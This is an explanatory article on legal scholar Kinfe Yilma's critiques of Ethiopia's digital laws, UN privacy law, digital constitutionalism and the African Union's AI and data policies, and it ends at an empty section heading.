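# Kinfe Micheal Yilma on AI, digital rights and governance in Africa

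## Who is Kinfe Yilma, and what does he find wrong with Ethiopia's digital laws?

Kinfe Micheal Yilma, who also publishes as Kinfe Yilma, is an Ethiopian scholar of law and technology. He writes on privacy, online speech and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). His work covers Ethiopian statutes, African Union policy and United Nations diplomacy. He joined the University of Leeds in 2024 and is a senior lecturer in its law school.

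His first law degree is from Addis Ababa University. According to the University of Leeds profile *Dr Kinfe Yilma*, he also holds master's degrees in information technology law (Oslo) and international law (Brunel), a Cambridge MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, and a doctorate in law from Melbourne. He lectured at Hawassa University early in his career, according to the author note to his article *The Internet and Regulatory Responses in Ethiopia*. Before joining Leeds, he was an associate professor at Addis Ababa University and a teaching fellow at Melbourne Law School.

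He has written or co-written three books: *Privacy and the Role of International Law in the Digital Age* (2023), *The Content Governance Dilemma* (2023) and *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He has advised the African Union Commission, the Internet Society and the government of Lesotho, and has occasionally advised the Ethiopian government, whose lawmaking he criticises.

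Most of his complaints about Ethiopia's digital laws are about how officials write them and whom they choose to enforce them. His most detailed example is the data protection law.

### A privacy regulator under the prime minister

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, store, use and share personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. In *Follies of Ethiopia's Data Protection Legislation*, Yilma (2025) says it has two aims, which are to let data move for legitimate purposes such as trade and to protect people's privacy. Early European laws gave more weight to the first aim, but modern ones prioritise privacy. The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970. Ethiopia's federal parliament passed its own, Proclamation No. 1321/2024, on 4 April 2024. Officials had been considering one since at least 2009.

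A data protection authority is the public body that enforces data protection law. It checks that organisations handling personal data meet their duties and that individuals can use their rights, for example to see or correct the data a company holds on them. Ministries, tax offices and local administrations also hold a great deal of personal data, so the authority has to regulate the government as well as business. Yilma therefore treats independence from the executive as the key feature of any such authority.

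An early draft of the Ethiopian law, from April 2020, had that feature. Yilma reviewed the draft article by article in the Ethiopia chapter of Dube and Singh's *Privacy and personal data protection in Africa* (2021), a survey of eight countries. It proposed an Ethiopian Data Protection Commission answerable to the House of Peoples' Representatives, the lower chamber of parliament. The House would appoint the commissioner and the deputies, who could not seek or accept instructions from anyone. The commission could audit organisations, investigate complaints, carry out searches, issue enforcement notices and refuse transfers of sensitive data abroad.

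The adopted law has no commission. It gives the role to the Ethiopian Communications Authority, the telecoms regulator.

The Authority's director-general, Balcha Reba, defended this choice at a parliamentary hearing on 10 January 2024. He said that a new institution would be redundant because the Authority's founding law already gave it a similar mandate, as Endale (2024) reported in *Critics fear Comms Authority personal data dominion, impartiality in legislative wrangle*. He also called the Authority a free and independent federal institution "accountable to the Prime Minister".

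Yilma answers both parts of the defence. On independence, he thinks the director-general refuted himself in a single sentence. The prime minister heads the executive and appoints both the director-general and the Authority's management board, and Yilma infers that the prime minister can also remove them. Yilma concedes that the founding law declares the Authority independent, but he finds this strange. On the mandate, he replies that the Authority regulates only telecoms, so any privacy powers it had could cover a phone company but not a district administration or an ordinary firm that processes customer records. Even within telecoms, the Authority's only duty on data privacy under the founding law is to "promote" it, and the Authority's own 2021 directive on consumer rights leaves the matter to a future data protection law.

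The 2020 draft is the main support for the argument about the prime minister, because it already provided for a more independent body. Without the draft, the argument is less conclusive, because executives appoint regulators in many countries, and a regulator's independence then depends on its budget and the rules for dismissal, which Yilma does not examine. The argument about telecoms refutes only the claim that a commission would duplicate existing work. The Authority's old limits do not prove that it is unfit for the new task, since parliament can expand a regulator's mandate by statute, and did so here.

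Others at the hearing shared his worry. Befekadu Hailu, who directs the Center for Advancement of Rights and Democracy, said that a government agency could not be free of executive influence. The legal director of the Information Network Security Agency, the state's cybersecurity body, was uneasy that the draft let regulatory officials also process data.

Yilma took a rather different view in his 2021 survey, written before any of this. Ethiopia then had only scattered privacy rules, in the constitution, the civil and criminal codes, and statutes on tax, health and identity cards. He judged that the draft law would largely bring the country into line with international practice, including the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on electronic transactions, personal data protection and cybercrime. He had been harsher in a column for the newspaper Addis Fortune (Yilma, 2020),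 where he said the same draft fell short in many ways and lacked the usual exemption for journalism. In the survey, he objected instead to the process. The ministry kept the drafting secret, then invited comments through a mailing list and an online form, and held no public consultation.

The survey also covers exemptions that the 2025 critique leaves out. The draft exempted data processing for national security, defence and public security, and let the prime minister certify the exemption. Even the independent commission Yilma wanted would therefore have had little control over some of the state's most intrusive uses of data. He also found a clause in the 2008 access to information law that might override the new rules for records held by public bodies. This concerned him because the government does much of the country's data collection.

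The Authority has moved slowly in its new role. In November 2025, about nineteen months after the vote, it previewed an online portal where organisations that handle personal data must register. Addis Fortune's *ECA Launches Digital Portal to Enforce Data Protection* called this the first practical step towards enforcement. Four supporting directives still awaited approval, and the Authority was still building its staff. The penalties it will help to enforce are heavy. An organisation's failure to report a data breach can bring up to three years in prison, according to Shega's *Ethiopia's Delicate Dance with Personal Data Protection*.

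None of this yet tests Yilma's prediction that the Authority is unlikely to give victims effective remedies or protect them from public bodies. How it handles a complaint against a ministry would be better evidence than a registration portal. The same problem may recur with AI, because *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes a draft law giving regulatory powers to a state institute that also develops and markets AI products.

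### Who rewrites the bills

Yilma sees the change of regulator as a symptom of a wider problem with how Ethiopia drafts its laws. Ministries and agencies usually draft the bills in their own fields and send them to the Ministry of Justice and the prime minister's office for comment. He approves of this because it leaves drafting to people who know the subject, but he objects when the Justice Ministry and parliament's standing committees then rewrite the text. As he reads the ministry's statute, it may draft its own laws, but it may comment only on whether another body's bill is consistent with the constitution and other federal laws. Members of parliament may propose legislation, but they lack the expert drafting offices that serve legislators in the United States and Britain.

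He also discusses two older laws, one on consumer protection and one on cybercrime. In 2013 a parliamentary committee revised or deleted about forty provisions of the consumer protection bill, and the final law has only forty-nine provisions. He thinks it was out of date for digital commerce from the start. Lawyers at the Information Network Security Agency drafted the cybercrime law in 2013, the Justice Ministry redrafted it, and parliament passed it in 2016 as Proclamation No. 958/2016.

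His own history of the cybercrime law complicates the charge, however. *Cybercrime Lawmaking and Human Rights in Ethiopia* (Yilma, 2021) describes the ministry's version as broadly similar in scope to the agency's. The largest change moved the lead in enforcement from the security agency and the police to the Attorney General, whose office had redrafted the bill. That looks like institutional self-interest rather than ignorance of the subject. One late change plainly improved the bill, which had allowed the security agency to search suspect computers by surprise without a court warrant. After public criticism, the final law required a warrant.

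The data protection law may be a poor example too. Yilma says only that he thinks a similar "misadventure" may have played a role in dropping the commission. But Yoseph (2023), in *Bill looks to grant Comms Authority control over data privacy*, reported that officials at the Ministry of Innovation and Technology, which had sponsored the 2020 draft, had themselves abandoned the commission and split its work between their ministry and the Authority. If the report is right, the bill's own sponsors made the change, so outsiders meddling with an expert text would not explain the decision, though it might still be a bad one.

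His demands for expert drafting and for consultation are also in some tension. He argues in the cybercrime article that a law needs "procedural legitimacy", which depends on who took part in making it, how openly it was made, and whether the drafters dealt with participants' concerns. Someone then has to turn the public's objections into amendments. In *Follies* he accepts that consultations can produce valid feedback but doubts that parliament should write the resulting changes. A professional drafting office inside parliament would be an obvious remedy, and his comparison with Britain and the United States suggests one, though he does not formally propose it.

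He is more persuasive on haste, because the evidence is in the laws themselves. His 2020 column complained that reformers were rushing several bills through at once, each drafted without regard to the others. The new telecoms law gave the Communications Authority tasks that already belonged to the innovation ministry and the security agency. The Authority's draft consumer directive used a notion of privacy that conflicted with the data protection bill. The English text of the cybercrime law requires service providers to keep traffic data for one year, but the Amharic text, which prevails, requires at least one year and so permits them to keep it indefinitely. The same law lets a court shift the burden of proof to the accused once the prosecutor has shown certain "basic facts".

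Yet he also objects to unnecessary human rights language in legislation. When a volunteer working group revised the cybercrime law after the change of government in 2018, he welcomed its corrections, which included putting the burden of proof back on the prosecutor, but criticised the new bill for "over-humanising" the subject. The bill repeated a general human rights clause that was already in the law and created crimes, such as incitement to genocide, that the Criminal Code already covers in any medium.

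### The law on hate speech and disinformation

One draft from that period did become law almost at once. Proclamation No. 1185/2020, which the Federal Negarit Gazette published as the *Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation* (2020), came into force on 23 March 2020. Its preamble sets out the government's case, describing hate speech and disinformation as threats to social harmony, political stability, national unity, human dignity, diversity and equality. It also accepts that limits on fundamental rights should be proportionate and narrowly tailored. The danger was real. CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, opposes much of the law, but its *Analysis of Ethiopia's Hate Speech Proclamation* (2020) agrees that hate speech had fanned ethnic clashes that killed thousands, and that false information in the media had often made them worse.

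The law defines hate speech as speech that deliberately promotes hatred, discrimination or attack against a person or identifiable group based on ethnicity, religion, race, gender or disability. Speech is disinformation if it is false, the speaker knew or should reasonably have known this, and it is "highly likely" to cause public disturbance, riot, violence or conflict. Liking or tagging a post does not count as spreading it. The law exempts academic work, news reports, political critique, art and religious teaching. Speech is also not disinformation if the speaker made a reasonable effort to check the facts.

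| Offence | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Up to 2 years | Or up to 100,000 birr |
| Hate speech that results in an attack | 1 to 5 years | None stated |
| Disinformation | Up to 1 year | Or up to 50,000 birr |
| Either offence through an account with over 5,000 followers, a broadcaster or print media | Up to 3 years | Up to 100,000 birr |
| Disinformation that results in violence or disturbance | 2 to 5 years | None stated |

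The English and Amharic versions differ here too. For accounts with over 5,000 followers, the English text makes the fine an alternative to prison, while the Amharic text imposes both. For disinformation that leads to violence, the English text prescribes "rigorous" imprisonment, the more serious kind, while the Amharic text prescribes simple imprisonment. If no violence follows, a court may order community service instead.

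Social media companies must try to prevent the spread of both kinds of speech, keep policies for doing so, and remove a post within twenty-four hours of being notified about it. The broadcasting regulator reports publicly on whether they comply, but the article on platform duties sets no penalty for a company that misses the deadline. In its legal analysis *Ethiopia*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 objected that the law does not specify who may send such a notification, so the government itself might be able to demand removals. Yilma does not make this objection in his column.

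His own criticism there is brief. He says that the law threatens freedom of expression and faces "insurmountable practical challenges", which he does not list. Early prosecutions lend some support to his concern about expression. CIPESA (2020) reported that prosecutors soon used the law to charge the journalist Yayesew Shimelis with trying to incite violence through false information. The exemption for news reports might protect a journalist at trial, but it does not prevent an arrest. defyhatenow's public guide, *Ethiopian Hate Speech and Disinformation Law* (2024), argues that courts should read the offences strictly and require the state to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, which would leave much to judges.

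Yilma's more distinctive objection is that Ethiopia has taken no tailored measures to protect free and fair elections from disinformation. In *On Disinformation, Elections and Ethiopian Law* (2021), which deals only with the disinformation half of the statute, he argues that the country's measures address the effect of disinformation on national security and social harmony. The statute's definition supports his argument, because a false story about a candidate or a false polling date could mislead thousands of voters without making a riot at all likely, and it would then fall outside the offence. Widening the offence to cover such cases would allow prosecutors to pursue more political speech, which is the danger he warned of in 2020. He cites other countries that have regulated online political advertising or taught media literacy. Ethiopia's law requires the broadcasting regulator to run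 media literacy campaigns but has no rules on political advertising.

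## What does he think the United Nations can do about privacy and AI?

Even a fully independent Ethiopian data protection authority would have no power over a foreign intelligence agency, and little over a social media company with no office in the country. Yilma's doctoral thesis, which Melbourne catalogues under the surname Desta, starts from this difficulty. *Reimagining international law of privacy in the digital age* (Desta, 2019) describes how threats to privacy have changed. They cross borders more easily, come from companies as well as states, and involve tools such as spyware and big data analytics, which work without people noticing. His main example is the 2013 leak by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence contractor, which revealed mass surveillance by US and British agencies, often with the cooperation of technology companies.

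He argues that national and regional law cannot meet these threats alone. Most countries lack either jurisdiction over the people responsible or the money to pursue them. The United States has jurisdiction over many of the largest companies, but its courts have refused to extend the international right to privacy to foreigners abroad. The European human rights system is the strongest regional one, but it has a backlog of cases and trouble getting states to comply. The Asia-Pacific has no comparable system, and the African system is short of resources. He also doubts that lawsuits can keep up with the technology.

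All this makes a good case for international rules, but it doesn't show that the United Nations (UN) can supply them. He spends two chapters explaining why the UN has not done so yet.

### Why he finds UN privacy law weak

The main binding rule is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that 172 states had ratified when he wrote. The article forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence, and unlawful attacks on honour and reputation.

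Yilma has several complaints about this wording. It covers reputation, which is a matter for defamation law and has no clear link to privacy. It also lists family and home as if they were separate from privacy, so the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, has applied the article to evictions and deportations. Unlike the articles on speech and religion, it has no clause that sets out when a state may restrict the right. States also disagree about whether it protects people outside their own territory. The Committee holds that it does, but the United States rejects this.

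He traces these faults to two causes. The first is the Cold War. The drafters copied Article 17 almost word for word from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which kept to general principles so that rival states could agree quickly. The rivals also wanted weak supervision. The Committee has eighteen part-time members, who meet three times a year for four weeks, and its decisions do not bind states. Individuals can complain only about states that have joined an optional protocol. When he wrote, 116 states had joined, but the United States was not among them.

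The second cause is that the drafters paid little attention to privacy. Charles Malik, who helped draft the Universal Declaration, recalled that they were thinking of discrimination, arbitrary arrest, religion and speech, and that it "never occurred to us that anything else was as important".

Inattention explains the wording better than Cold War rivalry does. The same rivals negotiated the treaty's article on freedom of expression and gave it a detailed list of permitted restrictions. Their rivalry can explain the weak Committee, but it hardly explains why the wording on privacy is vaguer than the wording on other rights.

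It is also unclear how much the vagueness matters. Anja Seibert-Fohr, a former member of the Committee, argues that the international law of privacy has no "blind spot", because the Committee can apply old words to new conditions, and that the gaps are in national law. Yilma replies that the Committee has barely tried. He found only four of its cases that touched on digital communications or the disclosure of personal information. But since the Committee was willing to stretch "home" to cover eviction, it could presumably stretch "correspondence" to cover email. Yilma also notes that nobody had yet brought it a complaint about surveillance, so the shortage of case law may be due as much to a shortage of complaints as to the text. He would answer that the Committee's weakness keeps complainants away, since Europeans can get a binding judgment from the European Court of Human Rights.

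The UN's rules on data protection are in a worse state. In 1990 the General Assembly adopted guidelines on computerized personal data files. They set out principles such as accuracy, security, a stated purpose and people's access to their own records, and ask states to write these into national law. Work on the guidelines began at a human rights conference in Teheran in 1968, but stalled because the Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted to stress the economic benefits of new technology, while Western states wanted to stress its dangers to rights. The drafters dropped proposed rules on damages and penalties, manufacturers' responsibility for security, and judicial control of automated decisions.

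Few people then used what was left of the guidelines. The UN asked states to report on their progress, but a 1998 report recorded no information from any of them on national legislation. A year later the Commission on Human Rights ended the follow-up, saying that states were "progressively" taking the guidelines into consideration. Most countries that wrote data protection laws in these years copied European models, largely to protect their trade with the European Union (EU). The Human Rights Committee had never cited the guidelines. Even the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, an independent expert whose post was created in 2015, advised countries to meet the standards of a Council of Europe convention instead.

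Other UN rules on personal data are scattered among agencies that take little notice of one another. UNESCO has declarations on genetic data, the refugee agency has a policy for its own files, and the International Labour Organization has a 1997 code on workers' data that refers to European instruments but not to the UN guidelines.

Companies fall largely outside the UN human rights system because human rights law binds states, which are supposed to control them. Yilma thinks this arrangement fails when states and companies collect data together. In 2003 a UN body proposed direct duties for corporations, but opposition forced the UN to withdraw them. The 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are voluntary. In 2014 the Human Rights Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to begin work on a treaty. The United States and Britain voted against it. An early text would have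 placed obligations directly on corporations, but the next one addressed mainly states.

### What internet bills of rights can do

Since existing law offers so little, Yilma looks for ideas in newer texts such as internet bills of rights. These documents, usually non-binding, list the rights people should have online. Campaign groups wrote most of them, and many appeared after the Snowden leaks.

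Italy's 2015 Declaration of Internet Rights is a good example. The president of the Chamber of Deputies started the project, a commission wrote a draft, and the public commented on it online. The declaration includes the right to "informational self-determination" (control over one's own data), the inviolability of a person's electronic systems and devices, and the right to be forgotten. Germany's Constitutional Court had already recognised the first right in 1983 and a similar right to the second in 2008, and the EU's Court of Justice had recognised the third in 2014. Yilma values such documents because they divide privacy into specific claims that a person could make against a government or a company.

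He asks three things of these bills:

| Role | What it would mean | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Freestanding | The bills become international law in their own right | Negligible |
| Contributory | They shape laws, court rulings and company practice | Negligible |
| Catalytic | They show what a later reform should contain | Real |

The first verdict is easy to accept. The bills come from many different bodies, usually in reaction to a scandal, and are often forgotten once it passes. Their concepts are loose, and few states have adopted such a bill. Nigeria's legislature passed a digital rights bill, for instance, but the president refused to sign it. On the second role, he sees traces of the bills in UN resolutions on "the right to privacy in the digital age", which campaigners had tried to influence, but he considers the effect slight. He applies the same three tests to those resolutions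 and reaches much the same result.

The third test is much easier to pass than the other two. Unlike a court's citation of a bill of rights, a bill's influence on a reform cannot be checked until the reform happens. The reform Yilma mainly has in mind is his own proposal, which has not yet been carried out.

### A new declaration and a forum

That reform has two parts. The first is a single new piece of soft law, such as a declaration, guideline or resolution, which states norms but does not bind states as a treaty does. Desta favours a General Assembly declaration to supplement Article 17. It would separate privacy from reputation, list specific privacy rights and specify when states may restrict them. It would confirm that the right applies across borders, restate the main data protection principles and call for independent oversight of surveillance. It would also set out the responsibilities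 of states, internet companies and others. The second part is a standing forum where governments, companies and campaigners would regularly discuss new threats to privacy, perhaps chaired by the Special Rapporteur.

He prefers this to several more ambitious schemes. Some scholars want every country to join the Council of Europe's data protection convention, but the convention lets states exempt national security and has no strong enforcement body. Others suggest a treaty under the World Trade Organization, which has avoided the subject of privacy and exists to promote trade. Creating a new UN privacy agency would also require a treaty. He argues that states negotiating any treaty would have to overcome disagreements over ideology, security and trade, and that enough of them would then have to ratify it.

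His remedy is more soft law, even though one of his main complaints about the UN's data privacy rules is that almost all of them are soft law, so states can ignore them. He calls this "(over) soft legalization".

He is aware of the tension, and part of his answer is convincing. He objects to the excess of separate non-binding texts, which the UN kept producing without giving any of them a working monitor or developing them into anything firmer. A single declaration that gathered the rules and elaborated a binding treaty article would be easier to find and cite. Soft law has also led to treaties before. UN guidelines on environmental impact assessment from 1987 contributed to a convention in 1991, and the Universal Declaration came before the two human rights covenants.

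His other arguments are harder to reconcile with the proposal. He faults a rival idea, a model law for national parliaments, partly because it would not be binding. He also says that the dispute over surveillance abroad needs something with more force than the Committee's non-binding comments. Yet the declaration he recommends would not be binding either. It would carry more political weight than a text by eighteen experts, because states would have voted for it, but the United States could vote against it or carry on as before.

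The best evidence that soft law can work in this field is the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The guidelines are also non-binding, and several members based laws on them. Yilma's explanation is that the OECD is small and its members largely agree with one another. The UN is much larger and its members agree less, so on his account a UN declaration would lack the conditions that helped the guidelines succeed.

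The forum is meant to provide the follow-up that the 1990 guidelines lacked. It might help states and companies agree on what the rules mean, but it could not make them comply. A later example from Yilma's work is discouraging. In 2019 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, launched a "Contract for the Web" at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Berlin, with Google and Microsoft among the contributors. Yilma now says that it appears to have faded into the background.

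### Digital constitutionalism and its critics

The bills of rights belong to a wider project called digital constitutionalism, which aims to limit state and corporate power online through constitutional principles. The name also covers scholarship about the project. *Reimagining digital constitutionalism* (Yilma, 2025) divides the history of the idea into four phases. In the first, around 2000, legal scholars asked how constitutional thinking might restrain software makers. In the second, Nicolas Suzor coined the term in a 2010 thesis about limits on private power. In the third, after the Snowden leaks, Lex Gill and colleagues used the term for the bills of rights as a group and included limits on states. In the current phase, scholars also apply it to EU regulations, European court rulings and Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post.

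Yilma dislikes the latest extension, which he thinks confuses the results of the movement with the movement itself. It has also attracted critics, who make rather different complaints:

- Róisín Costello argues that constitutionalism requires structural limits on power, binding rules, clear and non-arbitrary enforcement, and respect for fundamental rights. Company policies meet only the last, so calling them constitutional gives users false reassurance.
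- Jane Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller find the term so inconsistent that it explains little. They add that it may lend legitimacy to the companies' power.
- Petros Terzis thinks its supporters misunderstand how companies acquired that power in the first place.
- Monika Zalnieriute objects to the reliance on soft law and on procedures such as transparency, which she calls "procedural fetishism". She wants binding obligations, including a treaty.

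Yilma argues that digital constitutionalism is best understood as a "discourse", a continuing debate among many kinds of participant. It works more by urging than by commanding, and it brings change gradually. He disagrees with Edoardo Celeste, a leading scholar in the field, who sees it as an ideology. Yilma considers the initiatives too fragmented and short-lived for that.

This works well against the charge that the project is a cover for corporate policy. A survey by Dennis Redeker and colleagues found that civil society groups had proposed over two-thirds of the bills, and critics who look mainly at Meta miss them. The argument works less well against Costello. Yilma accepts that the initiatives lack key elements of constitutionalism and says that they only aspire to it. That is a fair description, but most of Costello's objection still stands, because readers may take "constitutionalism"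 as a guarantee even if it is meant as a hope. Yilma admits that scholars in his own camp are partly to blame for the confusion.

He answers Zalnieriute by pointing to the proposed treaty on business and human rights. More than ten years after the Human Rights Council began the process, states have not finished the text, and the United States has asked the drafters to abandon it. This is strong evidence that a treaty binding technology companies is a long way off. He then tries to show that soft law can achieve the same end more quickly. An EU expert group published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019, and the EU drew on them for its AI Act, a binding regulation adopted in 2024.

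The UN cannot easily follow this example, because EU institutions can turn guidelines into law that binds all members and the General Assembly cannot. Soft law may have sped up the AI Act, but a legislature was still needed to pass it.

Yilma's opinion of the bills of rights has changed somewhat. His 2017 article had the "virtues" of "multilateral digital constitutionalism" in its title, yet he now cites it for its criticism of the bills as momentary and sporadic. In the 2019 thesis he gave them little chance of becoming law or influencing it much. His 2023 Oxford book, *Privacy and the Role of International Law in the Digital Age*, also covers the bills that followed the Snowden leaks. In the 2025 article he still calls the movement fragmented, and lists a 2022 article of his own among the "sharp criticisms" of it. But he now credits the bills with "tangible progress, albeit gradual", through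 both their catalytic role and their contributory role, which he had earlier called negligible.

The new evidence for this is mixed. In 2016 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights took note of a campaigners' declaration on internet rights, and its own 2019 declaration deals with encryption, a common theme of the bills, so influence is plausible there. Yilma also mentions French and Costa Rican court rulings on internet access, but these date from 2009 and 2010, before most of the bills he discusses. For the EU's data protection regulation, the source he cites credits the Snowden leaks, not the bills that followed them. He concedes that it is hard to prove that a particular bill caused a particular law.

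*The Content Governance Dilemma* (2023), which he co-wrote, turns from privacy to social media. The "search for a global standard" in its subtitle is a search for a common basis for deciding what people may post. The Oversight Board illustrates the difficulty, since it judges Meta's decisions partly against universal human rights and partly against Meta's own policies. Yilma does not count the Board as digital constitutionalism, though he accepts that the movement may have helped create it.

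### From privacy to AI

Yilma regards the many statements of AI principles from governments, companies and campaigners as the latest generation of internet bills of rights. If he is right, they are likely to share the weaknesses of earlier ones, and someone has to turn them into working institutions. In *The Global Governance of AI*, Yilma (2026) considers whether the UN could do this, and ends by proposing what he calls a "constructive" approach. The word may echo his thesis, where he compared his own pragmatism with the "constructive approach" to human rights treaties proposed by John Tobin, one of his supervisors. Under Tobin's approach, interpretations of a treaty should be principled, practical, coherent and sensitive to context.

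The book looks to outer space and data governance for lessons. Judging by the thesis, the lesson from data governance may be that a late, diluted text with no effective follow-up will have little influence, even if every state accepts it. Outer space is a more hopeful precedent. The General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles in 1963, and a binding treaty followed in 1967. This supports his belief that soft law can lead to hard law. It also suggests that Cold War rivalry was less of an obstacle than his history of privacy law implies, at least where both sides wanted rules. AI differs because private companies develop most of the leading systems, and companies are the actors that are hardest to reach through UN human rights law.

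The book also draws on the Global Digital Compact, a soft-law agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The African Union used its own AI strategy in negotiating the Compact. In it, member states called for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's forty experts are to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings of the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

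This is close to what Yilma recommended for privacy in 2019, a non-binding text with a forum attached. The panel will also provide regular independent evidence, which his privacy plan did not include. With the 1990 guidelines, the UN depended entirely on what governments chose to report, and the panel's evidence will reduce that dependence. But neither body can require a state or a company to do anything. Governments writing the panel's findings into national law would be good evidence for his gradual approach. If they mostly copy European rules again, as they did with data protection, the UN will have repeated the failure he described.

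## What does he say the African Union's AI and data policies achieve?

Yilma thinks the African Union's digital policies offer its 55 member states so little that they copy European rules instead. This copying is also central to his criticism of the Union.

Heads of state meet in the Union's Assembly, which takes the most important decisions, and ministers meet in its Executive Council. A committee of communications ministers develops common digital strategies. The African Union Commission, in Addis Ababa, is the secretariat, and AUDA-NEPAD is a separate development agency. Unlike EU institutions, none of these bodies can pass a law that binds every member. Binding continental rules normally require a treaty, which applies only in the states that ratify it.

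### The treaty and the data framework

The Assembly adopted the Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime, in June 2014, but it did not take effect until 8 June 2023, after Mauritania became the fifteenth country to ratify it that May. The official list from the African Union (2024) shows 16 ratifications by July 2024. Nigeria and South Africa had signed without ratifying, and Ethiopia, Kenya, Egypt, Algeria and Morocco had done neither. The count was still 16 in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), which argues for ratification, puts it at 20, which would still leave out almost two-thirds of the members.

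In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo complain that African Union members avoided ratifying the treaty for ten years and wrote national laws inspired by EU and Council of Europe texts. This exaggerates the delay, since Senegal ratified in 2016 and fourteen others had followed by May 2023. But many states did bypass the treaty, including Kenya and Ethiopia, which passed data protection acts in 2019 and 2024 without having signed it.

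Yilma finds the Malabo treaty's treatment of its three subjects "exceedingly abbreviated", which may explain why national drafters took their wording from fuller European texts. Its brevity is less likely to explain the missing ratifications, since a short treaty should be easier to ratify. Chatham House has a better explanation. Malabo puts all three subjects into one instrument, while African countries generally legislate on data protection and cybersecurity separately, and they define cybercrime differently.

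The Union's next attempt was its Data Policy Framework, which the Executive Council endorsed in February 2022. In *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa*, Yilma (2023) found that the framework "offers little" to strengthen data protection at any level, from continental to national. He expected member states to ignore it, as they had ignored the Malabo Convention, because more progressive models already existed elsewhere.

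This is a narrow test, because the Union presents the framework as a blueprint for using data for innovation, competitiveness and development, as well as for governing it. Such a policy might help a ministry open its records to researchers even if it added nothing to privacy law. Yilma puts privacy ahead of the economic uses of data, as he does when writing about Ethiopia.

Another of his 2023 articles, *In Search for a Role*, examines the Union's part in digital policy more broadly. Tabani Moyo (2025), regional director of the media freedom group MISA, shares the doubt in its title. He said that the Union had been highly effective against colonialism but had "struggled to find its fit and purpose" in the digital economy.

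### Five years of drafting

The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the African Union's main policy document on AI. It covers fifteen areas of action, from regulation and research to start-ups and skills. Ministers asked for work on a common position in 2019, but most of the visible steps came in the last nine months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Communications ministers, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, ask member states to set up a working group on AI |
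| May 2022 | News emerges that AUDA-NEPAD and a Union panel on emerging technologies are drafting a strategy |
| November 2023 | The ministers approve a "conceptual framework" with the strategy's key elements |
| Early 2024 | The Executive Council endorses the framework and tells the Commission to speed up |
| March 2024 | The OECD hosts a dialogue on AI with the Union |
| April 2024 | The Commission holds online consultations on four topics |
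| May 2024 | A full draft is ready for validation |
| July 2024 | The Executive Council adopts the Strategy in Accra |

The working group, chaired by Egypt, was to develop "a single African AI Strategy", but little was heard from it for some time. When the 2022 draft surfaced, Yilma could not tell whether it came from the same process.

Yilma and Wodajo call the process rushed and opaque, and say the text was largely produced between April and July 2024. They are right that it was rushed. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), prepared with technical and financial support from UNESCO, is dated 9 May, only weeks after the consultations. The final text also contains mistakes typical of hurried drafting. The summary lists five focus areas, but the main text lists six. The drafters also misname ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and repeat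 a sentence almost word for word in two of the guiding principles.

Yilma's dates leave out the earlier groundwork, though. Lazzaro (2023) reported in *AI was at the top of the agenda* that AI was already prominent at the ministers' meeting in November 2023. The framework the ministers approved there gave the drafters an outline. "Opaque" is also a little strong, since the Strategy names dozens of contributors from Union agencies, regional bodies, the working group and the UN. But it does not list who took part in the April consultations or what the drafters changed as a result, which Yilma would need to know to judge whether participation made any difference.

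### Did the Union write it for the UN?

Yilma's boldest claim is that the Union wanted the Strategy mainly to state Africa's position in the negotiations on the UN's Global Digital Compact, and that the Strategy "can hardly be taken as an AI governance instrument".

His best evidence is a speech by Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chairperson of the Commission, at the meeting in Accra. Faki said that the Strategy and a companion document, the African Digital Compact, would "serve as advocacy instruments in favour of the African Common Position" in those negotiations. The Executive Council then asked member states to do three things:

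- support the implementation of both documents;
- have their diplomats at the UN argue for the African Digital Compact's main recommendations;
- take part in global negotiations on AI governance and promote the Strategy.

The African Union's *African Digital Compact* (2024) fits Yilma's account well. It covers digital policy in general under ten "pillars", and AI is the eighth. The Union presents the compact as Africa's contribution to the UN negotiations. It includes a chapter on how the compact relates to the UN draft and an appendix of guidance for African countries taking part in the negotiations.

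The AI Strategy fits Yilma's account less well. Participation in global AI governance is only one of its fifteen areas. Its timetable runs from 2025 to 2030, with a review in 2027, while the UN talks ended in September 2024, so a text intended only for those talks would have been out of date before its first phase began. The Council's first request was also about implementation, and its request to UN diplomats named the African Digital Compact, not the Strategy. Yilma's claims that advocacy was a major aim and that the UN timetable explains the rush are well supported, but he goes too far when he adds that the Union did not mean the Strategy to be a permanent continental policy.

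Advocacy might also be a worthwhile achievement, because countries with little AI industry of their own have few other ways to influence international AI rules. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats the Strategy as an example of how states can coordinate their positions before the final stages of international negotiations. She thinks it should be read together with the Malabo Convention, the Data Policy Framework and the Union's principles on free expression.

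Yilma doubts that this worked. He sees hardly any room in the Global Digital Compact's scientific panel and dialogue for the African "cultures, beliefs and values" that Faki had invoked. Later assessments differ. Musoni and Mabika write in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* that Africa moved "from bystander to active participant" in 2025. But according to iAfrica (2026), a report by the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, found that Africa had gained regulatory capacity but not meaningful influence over global AI rules. Both may be right, since taking part in negotiations does not guarantee influence over the result.

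### A plan without a law behind it

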